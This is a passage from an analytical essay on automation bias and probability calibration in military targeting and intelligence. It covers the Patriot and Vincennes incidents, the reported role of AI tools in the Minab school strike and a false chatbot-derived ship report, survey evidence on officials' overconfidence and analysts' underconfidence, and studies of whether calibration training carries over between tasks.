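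Patriot crews expected missiles because their task was to stop ballistic missiles and protect themselves from anti-radiation missiles, and they had no assigned role against aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied".

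The system was built for heavy missile attacks, in which people would be too slow to approve each shot. It operated largely automatically, and the Army trained its operators to trust the software. According to MIT Technology Review, the operators' screens showed icons representing the computers' conclusions. An icon for a ballistic missile does not show how close the computer came to classifying the object as something else. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not give the number of seconds crews had to question these icons, and the full report is classified.

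In 30 days, the batteries engaged all nine enemy ballistic missiles they faced, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The US Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18% of engagements, which matches two aircraft out of 11 engagements. Those two aircraft represent only about one in 20,000 sorties. An error rate that looks negligible to an engineer can therefore mean that nearly one in five engagements is against a friendly aircraft.

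The system may have produced other false classifications that did not end in a shot. If it had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, for example, it would have shown its operators 41 false missiles and nine real ones, so only 18% of missile icons would have represented real missiles. An operator who knew that the sky was crowded and that Iraq had launched few missiles would have had good reason to doubt an isolated icon. But that doubt would have been useful only if the operator could check the classification. The friend-or-foe signals performed "very poorly", as they had in many training exercises, and weak communications could leave a battery with little information from other radars.

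The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the friend-or-foe system, improving the picture that different air-defence systems share, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The last three seem at least as important as the first, because an operator who can veto a shot but sees only the icon has almost no evidence for deciding when to use the veto.

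The Vincennes crew acted against correct altitude data, whereas the Patriot operators acted on a false classification. An instruction to trust machines more might have saved the airliner, but it would have made the Patriot problem worse. The contrast is incomplete, because the Vincennes crew also accepted a misleading machine reading when they attributed a military code to the airliner. More useful advice would be to find out which reading the identification depends on and check that one first. On the Vincennes, this would have meant rechecking the code. The information coordinator did so and got only Mode III, but by then people in the control room were already calling the aircraft an F-14, and he seems to have remained convinced that it was one.

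### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall had separated the two by 2016. UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, but later reports give somewhat lower figures. A UN fact-finding mission has since found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack.

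How the school became a target is less certain. The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps choose and rank targets. Military Times reports that Maven uses Anthropic's Claude to help rank them. In March, former military officials blamed people for feeding Maven old data, and nobody had publicly established that AI helped select the school.

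Bloomberg published a fuller account in September, describing an internal Pentagon investigation. According to Hindustan Times' summary, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI and expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Orders for an overwhelming opening attack had shortened the time for finalising targets, and the military had cut its civilian protection staff. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

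These details come from officials describing a report that the Pentagon has not released. Palantir says that there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the further claim that Maven recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus said on 23 October, while the inquiry was still unpublished, that he believed a person had made the final decision. None of this shows that an AI system chose the school on its own.

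If the September account is right, staff read too much into the lack of a warning from Maven. A system that never checks the age of its data gives no warning whether a record is current or ten years old, so the lack of a warning should leave the probability of a mistake unchanged. Palantir reportedly added tools after the strike to re-examine the intelligence behind each target. The lack of a warning could then lower the probability of a mistake, by an amount that would depend on how many bad records the tools catch.

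The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. This average does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because many people worked in parallel and planners could have prepared targets in advance.

### The report about a Chinese ship

The only evidence for another case from the Iran war is a CNN investigation. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in the spring. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship but called off the operation. CNN had four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

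The sources said that a special operations analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. As with the Israeli intelligence reports described earlier, a commander might have had no way to tell that the main claim came from a machine.

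Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* says other officials found the mistake when they went back to the original data, with aircraft already in the air. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. One source said the report "almost started a war", but there is no public evidence of how China would have responded. No official finding had appeared by early October.

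*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but the public account does not include what else the analyst knew or how sure they were. The case also shows the value of time. A ship moves slowly enough for someone to reread its cargo list, whereas the airliner was closing on the Vincennes at about six miles a minute.

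### What incident reports cannot show

Investigators study these decisions because they went wrong, which makes it hard to tell what caused the errors. The Patriot crews relied on the same largely automatic system when they engaged the nine real missiles as when they engaged the two aircraft. Trust in the software therefore seems an obvious cause only if one reads about the aircraft alone. To learn whether trust leads to errors, researchers need to know how often operators trusted or doubted the system, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but uneventful decisions seldom leave a record of this.

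Later recollections are also unreliable evidence of what people believed at the time. Several members of the Vincennes crew remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet when the missiles hit. It was then at 13,500 feet and fell through 7,800 feet about half a minute later. The early official account contained similar errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first said that the aircraft had been diving outside its normal corridor, a version that might have remained accepted without the Aegis recording.

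Nobody on the Vincennes recorded a probability, so the captain's decision to fire could reflect either overconfidence or well-calibrated judgment with a low threshold for firing.

The incidents also combine expectation, short deadlines and heavy workloads, so they cannot show how much each contributed. Crist suggested that the Navy consider building measures of human performance into battle simulations, to test the effects of stress and overload. Such simulations could separately vary the warning a crew receives, the time it has and the number of tracks it faces. If operators also estimated the probability that each track was hostile before learning what it was, the results could show whether pressure makes them misread the evidence or only makes them more willing to fire.

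## How well calibrated officers and analysts are

The largest public collection of probability judgments by security professionals concerns world affairs, not targets. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 officials at four military schools: the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and Norway's school for defence intelligence. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries, and 73% were active-duty military. Officers who reach the rank of colonel normally have to study at such a college, so most of the military participants probably outranked the people who operate weapon consoles.

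Between 2015 and 2023, each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, which produced 63,130 judgments. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. In 50,408 cases, the officials answered with a number:

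| Stated probability | Share of statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |

When officials gave a probability of 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All 19 groups that took the survey were overconfident, as were both soldiers and civilians. Officials were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), Friedman has found similar biases in undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals. A military career seems to do little to prevent overconfidence on questions of this kind.

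### How knowledge can score worse than ignorance

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, and 68% of the officials did worse than that. Sixteen percent did worse than 0.335, the expected score for picking numbers at random.

The officials did know something, because the statements they rated at 90% were true much more often than those they rated at 10%. Suppose an official gives 90% to half the statements and 10% to the other half, and that 57% and 32% of them prove true, as in the survey. Overall, 44.5% of the statements are true, and the partition of the Brier score described earlier gives

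0.247 (uncertainty) + 0.079 (calibration error) − 0.016 (resolution) = 0.310

This official's knowledge improves the score by 0.016, but overconfidence worsens it by about five times as much. Saying 60% and 40% instead of 90% and 10% would have given a score of 0.235, better than professing ignorance, without any new knowledge. The real average was better than 0.310 because many answers were less extreme. Friedman also advises officials to express less certainty, and calculates that 96% of them would have scored better by doing so on every judgment.

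He also found that the more certain officials were, the worse they tended to score. When discrimination is this weak, giving probabilities far from 50% worsens anyone's score, so if two officials were equally knowledgeable, the one who gave more extreme probabilities would score worse. The finding therefore doesn't show that the most confident officials knew the least.

### Two minutes of reading

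Friedman randomly assigned 689 officials to read, before they began, that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better if they had expressed less certainty. The officials also saw a calibration curve, and they spent an average of two minutes on the material. Another 643 officials went straight to the questions.

The readers' average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and chance would produce one this large less than once in 1,000 times. The readers' answers were also closer to 50%, by 23 percentage points on average instead of 28, as if a typical answer had moved from 78% to 73%. Friedman attributes about 91% of the improvement to this lower certainty, with a plausible range of 65% to 148%. (A figure above 100% would mean that the reading also had other effects,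 which made scores worse.)

The improvement is large for something that took only two minutes. But the readers still did worse on average than someone who always said 50%, and they showed little sign of getting better at telling true statements from false ones. They mostly lowered their numbers, which helps people who are overconfident but would hurt people who are already too cautious.

Each official took only one survey, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted. Friedman acknowledges that some interventions may prime people only briefly, and that officials on a course may be unusually receptive. Training with repeated feedback might have a larger effect, but it was impossible in a single session.

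### The tendency to believe false statements

The officials were more overconfident when they thought a statement was true than when they thought it was false. Statements they rated at 90% were true 33 percentage points less often than that, while those they rated at 10% were true 22 points more often. The officials were apparently more prone to believe false statements than to disbelieve true ones, but the questions' wording could also have produced this pattern.

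Friedman wrote 280 questions in two opposite versions and gave each participant one version at random. For example, some people estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, or slightly less if a tie is possible. They added up to 110% on average, and to more than 100% for 244 of the 280 questions.

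Friedman offers two explanations. People may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or they may tend to agree with whatever someone puts to them.

If operators make the same error with targets, the wording on their screens matters. An excess of ten points across two opposite questions averages five points each, so a track that deserves 50% would get 55% whether the question was "Is it hostile?" or "Is it harmless?" Friedman calls the error a bias toward false positives, but if a system asked operators to confirm the label "harmless", the error would push them towards missing hostile tracks rather than raising false alarms.

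His remedy is to consider several possibilities at once. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Dividing 100% probability among centrifuges, rockets and other uses might have made the rocket explanation harder to overlook. An operator assessing a track could likewise divide 100% among a missile, a strike aircraft and an airliner.

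### Canadian analysts who were too cautious

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found the opposite bias in real intelligence work. They scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts made between 2005 and 2011 for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa, and in the internal versions of their reports they attached a probability to each forecast, such as 1 in 10 for "very unlikely". Two experts from outside the analysts' division later judged whether the events had happened.

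The average Brier score was 0.074, made up as follows:

0.240 (uncertainty) + 0.016 (calibration error) − 0.182 (resolution) = 0.074

About 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The calibration error was mainly underconfidence. The analysts were right an average of 7.6 percentage points more often than their probabilities implied. They were more underconfident about harder forecasts and about those that mattered more to policymakers.

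The scores leave out forecasts with no clear outcome and forecasts that used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to convert into a number. When Mandel and Barnes counted the vaguely worded forecasts as 50%, the average Brier score rose only to 0.097.

Underconfidence is also fairly easy to correct after the fact. Mandel and Barnes raised the odds implied by each forecast to the power of 2.2, so that 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, became about 92%, or 11 to 1. This shrank the typical gap between stated probabilities and outcomes from 12.7 points to 4.2. They chose 2.2 because it worked best on these forecasts, so it would probably work less well on new ones. They advise other organisations to study their own record before copying the correction. For example, it would raise the 90% judgments of Friedman's officials to 99%, even though those statements were true 57% of the time.

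### Why the results differ

**Difficulty.** People are usually more overconfident on harder questions and can be underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect. It arises when confidence changes less than accuracy does, for example when someone is 75% sure of every answer on both a hard test and an easy one.

This fits the contrast between the two groups. Most of Friedman's officials did not know the answers to most of the questions, while the Canadian analysts were writing about regions they studied for a living. But the effect doesn't explain why the Canadians were more underconfident about their harder forecasts. Even these may have been fairly easy for them. When an event that happened is paired with one that did not, the analysts had given the first a higher probability about 91% of the time among harder forecasts and 97% among easier ones, both far above the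 figure for Friedman's officials.

The effect also makes it risky to rank groups by overconfidence when they answered different questions. Friedman reports that the officials he studied were more overconfident than the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study in which events given a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time. Differences between the two sets of questions could explain part of that gap.

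The Canadian analysts wrote their own forecasts, so they had some freedom to make safe ones, such as that a country that has been at peace for years will probably not start a war in the next six months. *Limits of Prediction*, an article published by the CIA, claims that analysts do well when they extend present trends but are little better than random guessing at predicting a break from the norm.

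In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes looked for signs that easy topics explained analysts' skill in a larger set of 3,622 forecasts. Key judgments, which carry the most authority in a report, were as accurate as the whole set. Near-certain forecasts, a sign that the topic was easy, discriminated less well than the others. Neither result suggests that easy topics explain the analysts' skill. However, 1,609 of the forecasts, or 44%, were too imprecise to score.

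The choice of questions may have made the officials in Friedman's survey look more overconfident than they were. A survey writer who already knows the answers may pick surprising facts, and even well-calibrated people look overconfident on a quiz full of surprises. Asking each question in two opposite versions does not solve this, because both versions concern the same fact. The survey's forecasting questions are a better check, since nobody knew the answers when Friedman wrote them. Officials were even more overconfident on these, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out, because there were only 2,546 such judgments and the forecasting questions may have been harder.

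Friedman needed about 20 minutes per group to run the survey, process the answers and give feedback, so participants had at most 40 seconds per statement. The Canadian analysts had time to draft a report and consult other experts. The extra time could well explain some of the difference, but neither study varied it.

A manager reviewed each Canadian forecast, and other officials often commented on it, so the probabilities partly reflected the organisation's judgment. Review may have removed some wild claims. Friedman suggests that a varied group could overcorrect for its members' overconfidence and become too cautious, but he notes that like-minded colleagues can also make one another more extreme.

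Some evidence suggests that individuals can forecast well without a group. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, reanalysed forecasts by five US analysts working alone. Their average Brier score was 0.194, about the same as the 0.188 of a classified prediction market, in which many analysts bet on the same events. Reading the relevant intelligence reports improved the five analysts' score to 0.150. But the analysts also tended to overestimate the probability of events, similar to what Friedman found in his survey.

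The Canadian analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and policymakers, whereas Friedman's officials risked nothing by being wrong. Mandel and Barnes think this accountability made the analysts cautious, which would explain why they were most cautious on important subjects. Mandel and Barnes also cite an experiment in which accountability made people less overconfident when predicting others' personalities.

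Accountability seems the most convincing explanation for the analysts' underconfidence, since an analyst who fears a manager may write 75% instead of 90%. It is a weak explanation for their accuracy, because that fear doesn't help them predict who will win an election. Their good discrimination more likely comes from their knowledge of the region and the time they have to use it.

Nobody has given officers and analysts the same questions while varying the time, review and accountability, so these explanations remain hard to separate. Better records would help, but Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are. Every group in Friedman's survey told him that feedback on their accuracy was new to them.

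### What follows for operators

Friedman argues that intuitions like those in his survey matter in real decisions because first impressions anchor later judgments and tactical decisions often leave no time for careful analysis. If so, his results should be more concerning for an operator who has 40 seconds to judge a track than for an analyst who has a month to write a report.

Friedman qualifies the argument in a note, saying it is not obvious that intuition matters more at the tactical level than at the strategic one. Tactical decisions are faster, but senior officials may debate with less discipline. A more basic problem is that the officials in his study were judging matters such as defence budgets, not radar tracks. They had no sensor readings or machine recommendations, and they faced no approaching missile. An operator who has seen thousands of tracks and learned what they were might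 be as well calibrated as weather forecasters and bridge players, whom Mandel and Barnes describe as very well calibrated. The study of West Point cadets can't settle the question because the cadets stated no probabilities.

The survey is more relevant to what officers expect before a track appears, because its questions resemble questions about what another country is doing or will do. Suppose intelligence warnings lead an officer to think there is a 90% chance that the next unidentified aircraft is hostile, when the right figure is 57%. The aircraft then climbs, which an airliner is four times as likely to do as an attacker. Even if the officer reads the display correctly and updates as they should, their probability will fall only to 69%, whereas an officer who started at 57% would reach 25%.

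Whether miscalibration leads to too much force or too little depends on the decision threshold. The table below uses the officials' record to represent an overconfident operator, and the correction that Mandel and Barnes fitted to the Canadian forecasts to represent an underconfident one. The threshold is 80% when a wrongful engagement is four times as bad as a miss, and 20% when a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful engagement.

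| Operator | Stated probability of "hostile" | Actual share hostile | Threshold | Operator's choice | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% | 57% | 80% | Engage | Hold fire |
| Overconfident | 10% | 32% | 20% | Hold fire | Engage |
| Underconfident | 75% | 92% | 80% | Hold fire | Engage |
| Underconfident | 25% | 8% | 20% | Engage | Hold fire |

Mandel and Barnes consider underconfidence the lesser evil in intelligence work, where it makes a report less informative but seldom misleading. That reasoning does not apply to weapons. In the bottom row of the table, the underconfident operator fires at tracks that are harmless 92% of the time, because doubt keeps the stated probability that a track is hostile above a low firing threshold. Friedman's two minutes of reading would make that operator worse, so a unit would need to score its operators' judgments before deciding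 which way to correct them.

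## Whether calibration training carries over from one kind of task to another

Calibration training is practice or instruction meant to make people's stated probabilities match how often events happen. Friedman gave officials a two-minute reading which said that people like them were overconfident. A longer course shows each person their own record, so it could in principle help an underconfident operator as well as an overconfident one. Most courses use general-knowledge questions because the trainer already has the answers. Whether these courses help an operator depends on transfer, which means that training on one kind of task improves performance on another.

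### A round of calibration training

A typical round has four steps:

1. The trainee judges a set of statements, such as "Mars is farther away from Earth than Venus", and gives the probability that each answer is right.
2. The trainer reveals the correct answers.
3. The trainer compares the trainee's probabilities with the results. For example, the trainee may have said "80%" 20 times and been right 13 times, or 65%.
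4. The trainee adjusts and moves on to a new set.

*Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how people adjust their stated probabilities in calibration training. Those who find that their "80%" answers are right 65% of the time start saying "65%" when they have the feeling they used to call 80%. They can practise on hundreds of questions in a few hours.

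They need that many because a perfectly calibrated person who gave 20 answers at 80% confidence would still get 13 or fewer right about 9% of the time.

Researchers call the second step outcome feedback and the third performance feedback. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), Kelly and Mandel review earlier work and find that performance feedback improved calibration in several studies, with some exceptions. One of these studies, by Stone and Opel (2000), used slides of artworks, which are closer to an operator's images than quiz questions are. The evidence on outcome feedback is more mixed, and in one study this feedback pushed people from overconfidence into underconfidence. People might learn little from outcomes alone, because a single outcome seldom shows that a probability was wrong.

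Some courses add exercises. The commercial course that Kelly and Mandel tested, sold by Hubbard Decision Research, teaches the "equivalent bet". Trainees who have said "80%" imagine they can win $1,000 either by being right or by spinning a wheel that pays out 80% of the time. If they prefer the wheel, they are less than 80% sure and should lower the number; if they prefer to bet on their answer, they should raise it. In another exercise, the premortem, trainees assume their answer is wrong, explain how that could have happened, and revise their estimate.

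### How much people improve with practice

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave participants 11 sessions of 200 judgments each, with detailed feedback after every session. The participants improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before any training.

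Such rapid learning means training can be short, but it also suggests that people learned something simple. People can discover from one round of feedback that their probability estimates are generally too high. Learning to tell which answers deserve a high probability would probably take longer.

Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report of a research programme for the US Navy, concludes that personal feedback reduces overconfidence but that simply warning people about it does not. Friedman's experiment seems to contradict the second claim, but his officials saw a calibration curve as well as a warning, and with more than 1,300 participants he could detect a modest effect that a small experiment might easily miss.

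Forecasting tournaments, in which people estimate the chances of real events over many months, provide a longer test. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang and colleagues (2016) criticise earlier training research for relying on poorly motivated students and on single sessions, which cannot show whether training has a lasting effect or only briefly reminds people to think harder. In the four years of tournaments they studied, training that took less than an hour improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% relative to untrained forecasters. A 10% improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18.

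This is good evidence that short training can help with real forecasts, but weaker evidence of transfer, because the training was designed for the kind of question the forecasters later answered. Kelly and Mandel also cite a 2017 analysis by Moore and colleagues, in which training with performance feedback was associated with better calibration because forecasters became less overconfident.

### Lower confidence or better monitoring

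Training can improve a person's calibration by lowering their confidence in everything or by helping them recognise which of their judgments are sound, a skill psychologists call monitoring.

Suppose an operator says "90% hostile" about every track the system flags. At one post, 60% of these tracks are hostile, and the operator's Brier score is 0.33. At another post, where the sensors are better, 90% are hostile and the score is 0.09. If a course teaches the operator to say "75%" instead, the score at the first post improves to about 0.26, because the probability is now only 15 points too high. At the second post, the score worsens to about 0.11, because the operator's probability used to be correct and is now 15 points too low.

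An operator with better monitoring would lower the number only where it was too high:

| Probability stated at each post | First post (60% hostile) | Second post (90% hostile) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at both | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 75% at both | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 60% at the first, 90% at the second | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

If two posts flag equal numbers of tracks, and 90% are hostile at one post and 60% at the other, then 75% of all the flagged tracks are hostile. An operator who always says "75%" would therefore appear perfectly calibrated on a curve drawn from the combined record. But if operators fire only when they judge the probability to be at least 80%, this operator would never fire, even at the post where 90% of flagged tracks are hostile. Researchers have to test people on easy and hard cases separately to find out what a course has taught.

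Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) ran such a test in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* They brought back 15 people they had trained three months to a year earlier and compared them with 12 untrained people and eight experts. The experts, who included Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, were psychologists and research assistants who knew the literature on overconfidence. Everyone answered 500 two-choice questions, such as which of two cities has more people. On average, participants got 81% of the easier half right and 58% of the harder half.

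| Group | Answers correct | Average confidence compared with accuracy | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | 6 points too high | 0.37 |
| Trained | 67% | 3 points too low | 0.30 |
| Experts | 75% | 7 points too low | 0.60 |

The last column divides the rise in a person's average confidence from the hard questions to the easy ones by the rise in their accuracy. An ideal judge would score 1, and someone equally confident about both sets would score 0. The trained group was less confident than the untrained group and had less than half its calibration error, so the training seems to have had a lasting effect. But the trained group was no better at adjusting its confidence to the difficulty of the questions.

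Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that the trained group was well calibrated because the test happened to be about as hard as the training questions, so the level of confidence the group had learned suited it. They estimate that the trained group would be best calibrated on a test where people got 63% of the answers right, and the untrained group on one where they got 78% right. On a fairly easy test, the untrained group might therefore appear better calibrated. Similarly, an operator trained on difficult trivia could be worse calibrated than an untrained one when working with clear sensor readings.

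The experts were more sensitive to difficulty than the other groups, but their result is harder to interpret because they also knew more of the answers and had chosen to study confidence for a living. Perceptronics later summarized this experiment by calling their lower confidence a "technical correction" and describing them as no more sensitive to their own knowledge than untrained people. That conflicts with the original figures, which are the better evidence. The experts did overcorrect, though, and all eight were underconfident overall.

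### Learning from a cautious AI

An operator who works with a machine might learn calibration by watching its confidence scores. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested this idea on 300 American adults recruited online. They judged how likely it was that an image of a white blood cell showed a "blast", an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer.

The participants were beginners who studied 40 examples and then judged 100 cells, learning the right answer after each. For the next 100 cells, they saw an AI's prediction after each of their own judgments. Finally, they judged new cells with no feedback and no AI. The AI was right about 94% of the time, and participants knew this. One group of 100 saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another group saw recalibrated probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for more than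 four-fifths of the cells. The remaining group saw only the AI's label.

The AI's developers had trained it on probabilities from human annotators, so it expressed a human level of doubt while being more accurate than that doubt implied. The miscalibration was not introduced for the experiment.

Average calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities, but barely changed in the other two groups. All three groups started at about 70% accuracy and improved by three or four percentage points, so the cautious display gave no clear advantage in telling the cells apart.

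The researchers also checked whether people had learned which cells deserved more doubt. They applied a mathematical correction that cancels any uniform change in confidence and looked for any remaining improvement. They found only a slight one, no larger for people who had seen probabilities than for those who had seen labels. This suggests that people had copied the machine's general level of caution but had not learned which cells called for more of it. The check was exploratory and relied on comparing curves by eye, but it agrees with the other results.

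*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025) in which working with an AI shifted people's confidence towards the AI's average confidence. Most of the participants were overconfident to begin with, and as a group these people became worse calibrated. They were identifying objects in images alongside an accurate machine, which is closer to an operator's task than a quiz is. The results suggest that a target-recognition aid with excellent calibration could be a poor tool for training operators' calibration. Its confidence would usually be high, and justifiably so, but an operator who is right 70% of the time should not copy it.

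A training simulator could show more cautious scores than the real system does. The researchers say that anyone doing this should disclose it and keep the accurate probability available. More cautious scores would also be wrong for an operator who is already too cautious. The experiment took about an hour and tested people on the same kind of image they had practised on, so it cannot show whether the benefit lasts or carries over to another task.

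### From general knowledge to a trainee's own field

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest carry-over to several related probability tasks and none to two others. Adams and Adams's 1961 result was more encouraging. People who trained on a series of tasks also became better calibrated on a separate one, although they improved less than on the tasks they had practised. The variety of tasks may have helped them see that the same lesson applied to all of them.

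Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, asked whether general calibration training would carry over to a professional subject. They studied 54 current and recent students at a petroleum engineering school in Australia. For each question, the students gave a numerical range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. A perfectly calibrated student's ranges would contain the answer 80% of the time.

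All the students first took a general-knowledge test. The 25 in the trained group then received a personal report showing their calibration curve, how they compared with others, and how their ranges compared with the true answers. It included advice to give wider ranges if they had been overconfident. Both groups then took a second general-knowledge test and a test on petroleum engineering, with questions such as how many times stiffer a hard sandstone is than coal.

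The trained students captured 42% of the answers on the first test and about 60% on the second. On petroleum questions, they captured 50%, no more than the 29 untrained students did. Training on the general questions therefore gave them no visible advantage in the subject they were studying.

Babadimas and colleagues point out that 50% was better than the 42% the trained students had started with. By that measure, nearly half of the improvement carried over. The comparison with untrained students is more convincing, because both groups answered the same petroleum questions. But the study was too small to rule out partial transfer. Even the full effect on general questions was barely statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed an effect half as large. The researchers also moved two students who had failed a quiz on the training material into the untrained group, which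 made the groups less comparable.

Babadimas and colleagues favour the explanation that the students did not realise that advice about trivia also applied to sandstone. If so, telling trainees to apply the lesson to their own work might help, though the study did not test this. An instructor could easily add such a reminder to an operator's course, but it would help only if operators erred in the same direction in the training task and in their work.

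### Intelligence analysts and two kinds of question

In Kelly and Mandel's study of calibration training, errors on two kinds of question ran in opposite directions. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts, most of them civilians, took the three-to-four-hour Hubbard course. About a week before the course, and again usually within a few days after it, they answered 20 questions of each kind about the populations of large cities. For one kind, they judged whether a statement was true and gave a probability from 50% to 100% that they were right. For the other, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

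Before the course, the analysts' ranges were much too narrow, which is a form of overconfidence. Afterwards, the ranges contained the correct answer more often. But the analysts were already underconfident on the true-or-false questions, and the course made them more so. Their accuracy on these questions fell from 80% to 76%, which could be due to chance, and their confidence fell even more.

Averaged over both kinds of question, the analysts' overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points before the course to 1 after it, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in that average. When Kelly and Mandel ignored the direction of the errors, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell only from 33 points to 19.

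Analysts' improvement on one kind of question was almost unrelated to their improvement on the other, with a correlation of −0.06. Kelly and Mandel argue that better monitoring should have helped with both kinds, and conclude that the course mainly made people less confident.

The opposite changes in calibration support that conclusion more strongly than the lack of correlation does. Each test had only 20 questions, so luck would typically shift the score of someone who averages 80% correct by about nine percentage points. The difference between two such scores would be even noisier, which could hide a real link between the gains. The study also had no untrained group, so taking a similar test a second time might explain some of the change.

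The course content may have contributed to the result. Trainees heard much more about overconfidence than about underconfidence, and in a premortem people consider only why they might be wrong. A more balanced course would also have them consider why they might be right, and would teach cautious trainees to raise their probability estimates. It is unknown whether such a course would improve monitoring.

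Deciding whether a track is hostile or harmless resembles answering a true-or-false question, and the course increased the analysts' error on questions of that kind. Giving a range is more like estimating how many vehicles are hidden in a wood. A unit that tested its operators only on ranges could therefore conclude that a course had worked when it had made their target identifications worse.

### Skill that stays in one field, and caution that travels

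The psychologist Gideon Keren reported in the 1980s that weather forecasters, despite their excellent calibration at work, did no better than students on general-knowledge questions. The forecasters had learned from years of feedback at work, so the comparison tests whether calibration carries over from a job to general questions, whereas an army would need it to carry over from a general course to a job. The result still suggests that the forecasters' calibration depends on knowing the weather, including how often it rains after a particular pattern of pressure and cloud. An operator might likewise need to learn how often a particular radar picture turns out to be an airliner, which no general course can teach.

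The best evidence for wide transfer comes from a 1999 study by Bornstein and Zickafoose, described by Babadimas and colleagues. Training on general-knowledge questions reduced people's overconfidence in their memory of an event they had witnessed. Remembering what a person looked like is very different from answering trivia. The result is relevant to soldiers because they also have to judge how well they saw someone.

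But the training did not improve the witnesses' overall calibration or their ability to tell their correct memories from their mistaken ones. Lowering average confidence may not improve calibration if, for example, people also become less sure of the memories they had judged correctly. This result is consistent with the findings on intelligence analysts. Training can make people more cautious on a very different task without making them better at telling which of their answers are right, and that caution will help only if they were overconfident to begin with.

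### When a sensible judge looks miscalibrated

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) raise a more basic objection in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, suggesting that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". They show that people should always expect to be well calibrated if they learn every outcome before making their next judgment. If they do not learn the outcomes, they should expect this only if they regard the events as independent.

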